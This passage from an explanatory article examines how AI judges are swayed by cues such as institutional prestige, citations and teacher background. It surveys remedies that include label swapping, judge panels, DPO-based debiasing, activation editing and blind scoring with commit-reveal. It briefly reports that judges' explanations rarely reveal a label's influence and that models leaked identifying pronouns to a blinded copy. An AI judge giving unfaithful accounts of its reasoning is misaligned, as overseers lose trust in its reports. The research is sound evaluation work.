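Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than a note asking the model to check for one. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A developer who wants a judge to benefit from an earlier review can therefore pass on the review's questions without its conclusions.

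Strict instructions can also make a judge worse at detecting real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, the better answer gave complete evidence, while the worse one omitted a step but displayed citations and source labels. Two human annotators both preferred the better answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

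When a fairly strict prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to put correctness first and ignore citations, it chose the better answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, which the researchers intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer just 2% of the time. The judges no longer rewarded citations, but they also stopped rewarding complete evidence.

Zhao and colleagues restored the judges' ability to tell better answers from worse ones by using two separate requests. In the first, each answer was rewritten as a plain record of its conclusion, support and missing evidence, without the source labels. In the second, the records were compared. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. This cost five to six times as much as a single judgment. Part of the judging took place in the first request, since it included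 identifying missing evidence.

### Swapping labels and adding judges

When a cue can't be deleted, a developer can score the work under several labels and average the results. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 points for Cambridge and nothing for Savannah State. If it scores every paper once under each name, each paper's average rises by 0.4 points, and the real affiliation no longer affects the result. This works however strong the preference is, as long as every paper gets the same labels.

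Swapping labels and averaging the scores works less well if a label affects each text differently, as filenames did in Popov's experiments. If the Cambridge label adds 0.8 points to one paper and subtracts 0.4 from another, averaging still leaves the first 0.4 points too high and the second 0.2 too low. These errors no longer depend on where the authors work, but a blind score would avoid them. Swapping is therefore most useful where some label is unavoidable, such as "he" or "she" in a reference letter. It also can't help with cues in the writing itself.

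Using several judges is another remedy, but it has a different weakness. The table shows how many points a famous name adds to one paper's score from each of three invented judges. In the first column, the judges have only individual biases. In the second, they also share a preference worth half a point.

| Judge | Quirks only | Quirks and a shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| B | −0.2 | +0.3 |
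| C | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 |

Averaging the scores of several AI judges cancels their individual quirks but not a preference they share. If each of a hundred judges adds half a point for reputation, their average will still include that half point. This is a realistic problem, because all nine models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested favored highly ranked institutions.

AI judges also share many other errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten judges. If r is the average correlation, n judges contain about as much information as

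n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth only two to two and a half independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using models from different families does not make their errors independent when all the judges get the same prompt. These experiments measured errors in general, not favoritism toward famous authors, but they give reason to doubt that models from different companies will correct one another.

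Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted verdicts to find the errors that judges share. For reputation, a swap test on each judge would serve a similar purpose. If all the judges favor the same universities, the developer should hide the universities' names instead of relying on the judges' average.

### Training the judge to ignore the cue

Researchers can try to train the judge so that a cue left in the prompt has no effect. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, tested this on ratings of teaching, for which they had human experts' scores. They asked seven language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of American mathematics lessons on seven qualities, including classroom management and instructional support.

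Along with the transcript, the models saw a statement about the teacher's experience, education, certification, or race and gender, or about the person asking for the rating. Each kind of statement had two versions, for instance that the teacher had taught mathematics for over ten years or had never taught it before. The researchers measured the average difference in ratings between the two versions.

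The largest effect of a fact about the teacher came from university coursework. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated instructional support 1.48 points higher on a seven-point scale when the teacher had taken many courses in mathematics and teaching than when the teacher had taken none. A stated opinion could have an even larger effect. GPT-5's rating of instructional support changed by 2.82 points depending on whether a teacher coach said they would give the lesson a 7 or a 1. By comparison, repeating an identical request for a classroom management rating changed the rating by at most 0.05 points on average.

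The larger commercial models agreed more closely with the experts than the small open ones, but they were often more sensitive to the statements. Ratings of student engagement changed least, which would be expected if the models treated the statements as information about the teacher rather than the students.

Nam and Demszky first tried simpler remedies on GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging five answers raised the effect of experience on GPT-5's classroom management ratings from 0.37 to 0.43 points. Averaging reduces random variation, but the statement about the teacher's experience had shifted the average itself. Telling GPT-5 to consider only relevant information raised the effect to 0.45. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, though not consistently. It reduced the effect on Llama's classroom management ratings from 0.36 to 0.08 but raised the effect on its student engagement ratings from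 0.07 to 0.13. The reasoning focused on strengths when the teacher was described as experienced and on weaknesses when the teacher was described as new.

The researchers then trained four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. For each answer, let R be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The loss for one pair is

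loss = −log σ(β × (log R(chosen) − log R(rejected)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β sets how strongly the model must separate the two answers. As with reward models, only the difference counts. If training makes the chosen answer ten times less likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss still falls, and the model may end up writing something else entirely.

Something like this happened when Nam and Demszky used standard DPO. They trained each of the four models in two ways, once with the expert's score as the chosen answer and once with the model's own unswayed answer. In five of the eight runs, the trained model gave every transcript the same score, so it would pass any swap test but be useless as a judge. In the other three runs, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.08 or lower.

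The paper's own variant, Debiasing-DPO, uses the model's written reasoning as well as its score. The model assesses each transcript twice, first without the statement about the teacher and then with it. The reasoning from the first assessment becomes the chosen answer, and the reasoning from the second becomes the rejected one. During training, the prompt includes the statement for both answers, so the model learns to reason as if the statement weren't there. A second term in the loss rewards the model for predicting the experts' scores, which discourages it from giving every transcript the same score.

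The training used only statements about experience. The table shows results for instructional support before and after training, on transcripts and statements the models had not trained on. The correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the transcripts matched the experts' ranking, with 1 meaning the same order.

| Model | Effect of experience (points) | Rank correlation with experts |
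|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.21 |

Nam and Demszky report that, after training, bias fell by 84% and accuracy rose by 52% on average. The reduction in bias was similar across all four models, ranging from 81% to 92%. The average gain in accuracy came mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose by more than 160% from a very low start, while the other three models improved by about 16% on average. All four correlations were still below 0.25 after training, and Qwen2.5 7B's errors were typically larger than before.

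This accuracy gain does not refute the view that context makes scores more accurate, because the experiment did not test that view. The researchers attached the same kinds of statements to every transcript, whoever the teacher really was, so the statements contained no information about the lesson. Ignoring them could not make the scores less accurate. The training also taught the models the experts' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, that alone raised the correlation to 0.29, even though the effect of experience grew to 1.20 points.

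The experiment does show that a judge can become much less sensitive to a cue without becoming worse at ranking the work. But a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom, so true background information might help. To test this, researchers could give the model each teacher's real experience and see whether its ratings came closer to the experts'. A model that has learned to ignore experience would ignore this information even when it is accurate.

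The training also transferred poorly to unrelated cues. The models became less sensitive to most statements about education and certification, which they had not trained on. But Qwen2.5 7B became more sensitive to the coach's stated rating, whose effect rose from 3.22 to 3.83 points. A developer would have to test each kind of cue separately because, as with corrections to reward models, a model that improves on one may still have a problem with another.

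Karvonen and Marks instead edited the models' internal calculations while the models were running. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for prompts about different groups and found a direction along which the groups differed. If v is the model's current list of numbers, u is that direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit replaces v with

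v − (v · u − b) × u

This method moves every applicant to the midpoint between the groups and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. It kept differences in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points, even in the realistic prompts where warnings had failed. It also reduced the effect of the college names, which suggests the models had been responding to the race those names implied and not only to the colleges' prestige.

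The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a conference that rents a commercial model can't use it. It lowered some models' scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7%. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender. A direction for prestige may be harder to separate from the quality of the work, because prestigious sources and good work often appear together in models' training text.

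### Scoring first and revealing the source later

The remaining approach is to delay the source information. The judge scores the work blind, and the software saves that score. After that, a judge sees who made the work and answers a separate question, such as how likely it is that the authors collected the data as described. This addresses the main weakness of blinding, which is that it discards useful information.

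Christian and Mazor tested something close to this by giving each model the full scenario, along with the answer from a blinded copy of itself, and asking for a final decision. The models mostly accepted the blind answer. Their decisions came closer to truly blind decisions than under any instruction, and the researchers no longer found significant bias for or against any group.

The models did not always accept the blinded copy's judgment. In a second test, which involved disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 went along with its blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user, but only 76% when it sided with the other person. This bias towards the user remained, but anyone could see it by comparing the model's answer with the copy's. The models also rarely consulted a blinded copy on their own initiative, even when told to ignore race and gender, and they sometimes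 left revealing pronouns in the text they sent to it. The surrounding software should therefore do the blinding.

A saved blind score is only useful if nobody can change it later. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-reveal protocol, in which the judge has to commit to its score before learning whose work it was. In the usual form of this protocol, the judge publishes a code calculated from the score and a random number. The code doesn't reveal the score, but once the score and the number become public, anyone can check that they match the code. In the paper's experiment with seven judges, revealing which model had written an answer had a negligible effect on scores for factual questions but a significant one for geopolitical questions. The protocol proves that the judge committed to its score before being told who the author was, but the judge may still have recognized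 the author from the style.

Neither experiment included a separate question about trustworthiness, so the last stage remains a proposal. It would work best with specific evidence, such as whether other laboratories have reproduced the team's earlier results. The question should go in a new request that omits the blind score, since that score could anchor the answer. The answers could still favor famous universities, but they would be on record, so researchers could check them. For example, if a judge gives many teams an 80% chance of having sound data, about 80% of those teams should pass a later audit.

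This record would improve on the explanations judges now give, which rarely reveal a label's influence. Marioriyad and colleagues hold that a faithful judge should either be unaffected by such a label or openly acknowledge that the label changed its judgment. Staged disclosure makes the second option possible without relying on the judge to report its own reasoning honestly.

People who think reputation improves accuracy could accept this arrangement if the trust answer counts toward the decision. An editor could combine it with the blind score using a published weight, so that reputation counts only once. The same people might still object that a reader sometimes needs to know the source to interpret the work, for example to judge whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or a mistake. Brown and colleagues make a related argument that judges should learn how far to trust earlier reviews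 instead of never seeing them.

People who think each work should be judged on its own content could accept staged disclosure on the stricter condition that the trust answer never changes the content score. If the trust answer is low, the editor could ask for the raw data instead of lowering the score. This extra check would still burden authors with little reputation, but they could pass it by showing their work. In a contest such as a best-paper prize, the blind score alone would decide the winner.

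People who compare AI judges with human reviewers would ask whether an AI that scores a work before seeing the author's name makes fewer or less biased errors than the reviewers it replaces. Journals could use the same procedure with human reviewers by asking for a score before revealing the name. But a reviewer who has already seen the name can't choose to forget it, whereas a developer can start a new copy of the model that hasn't been shown it.
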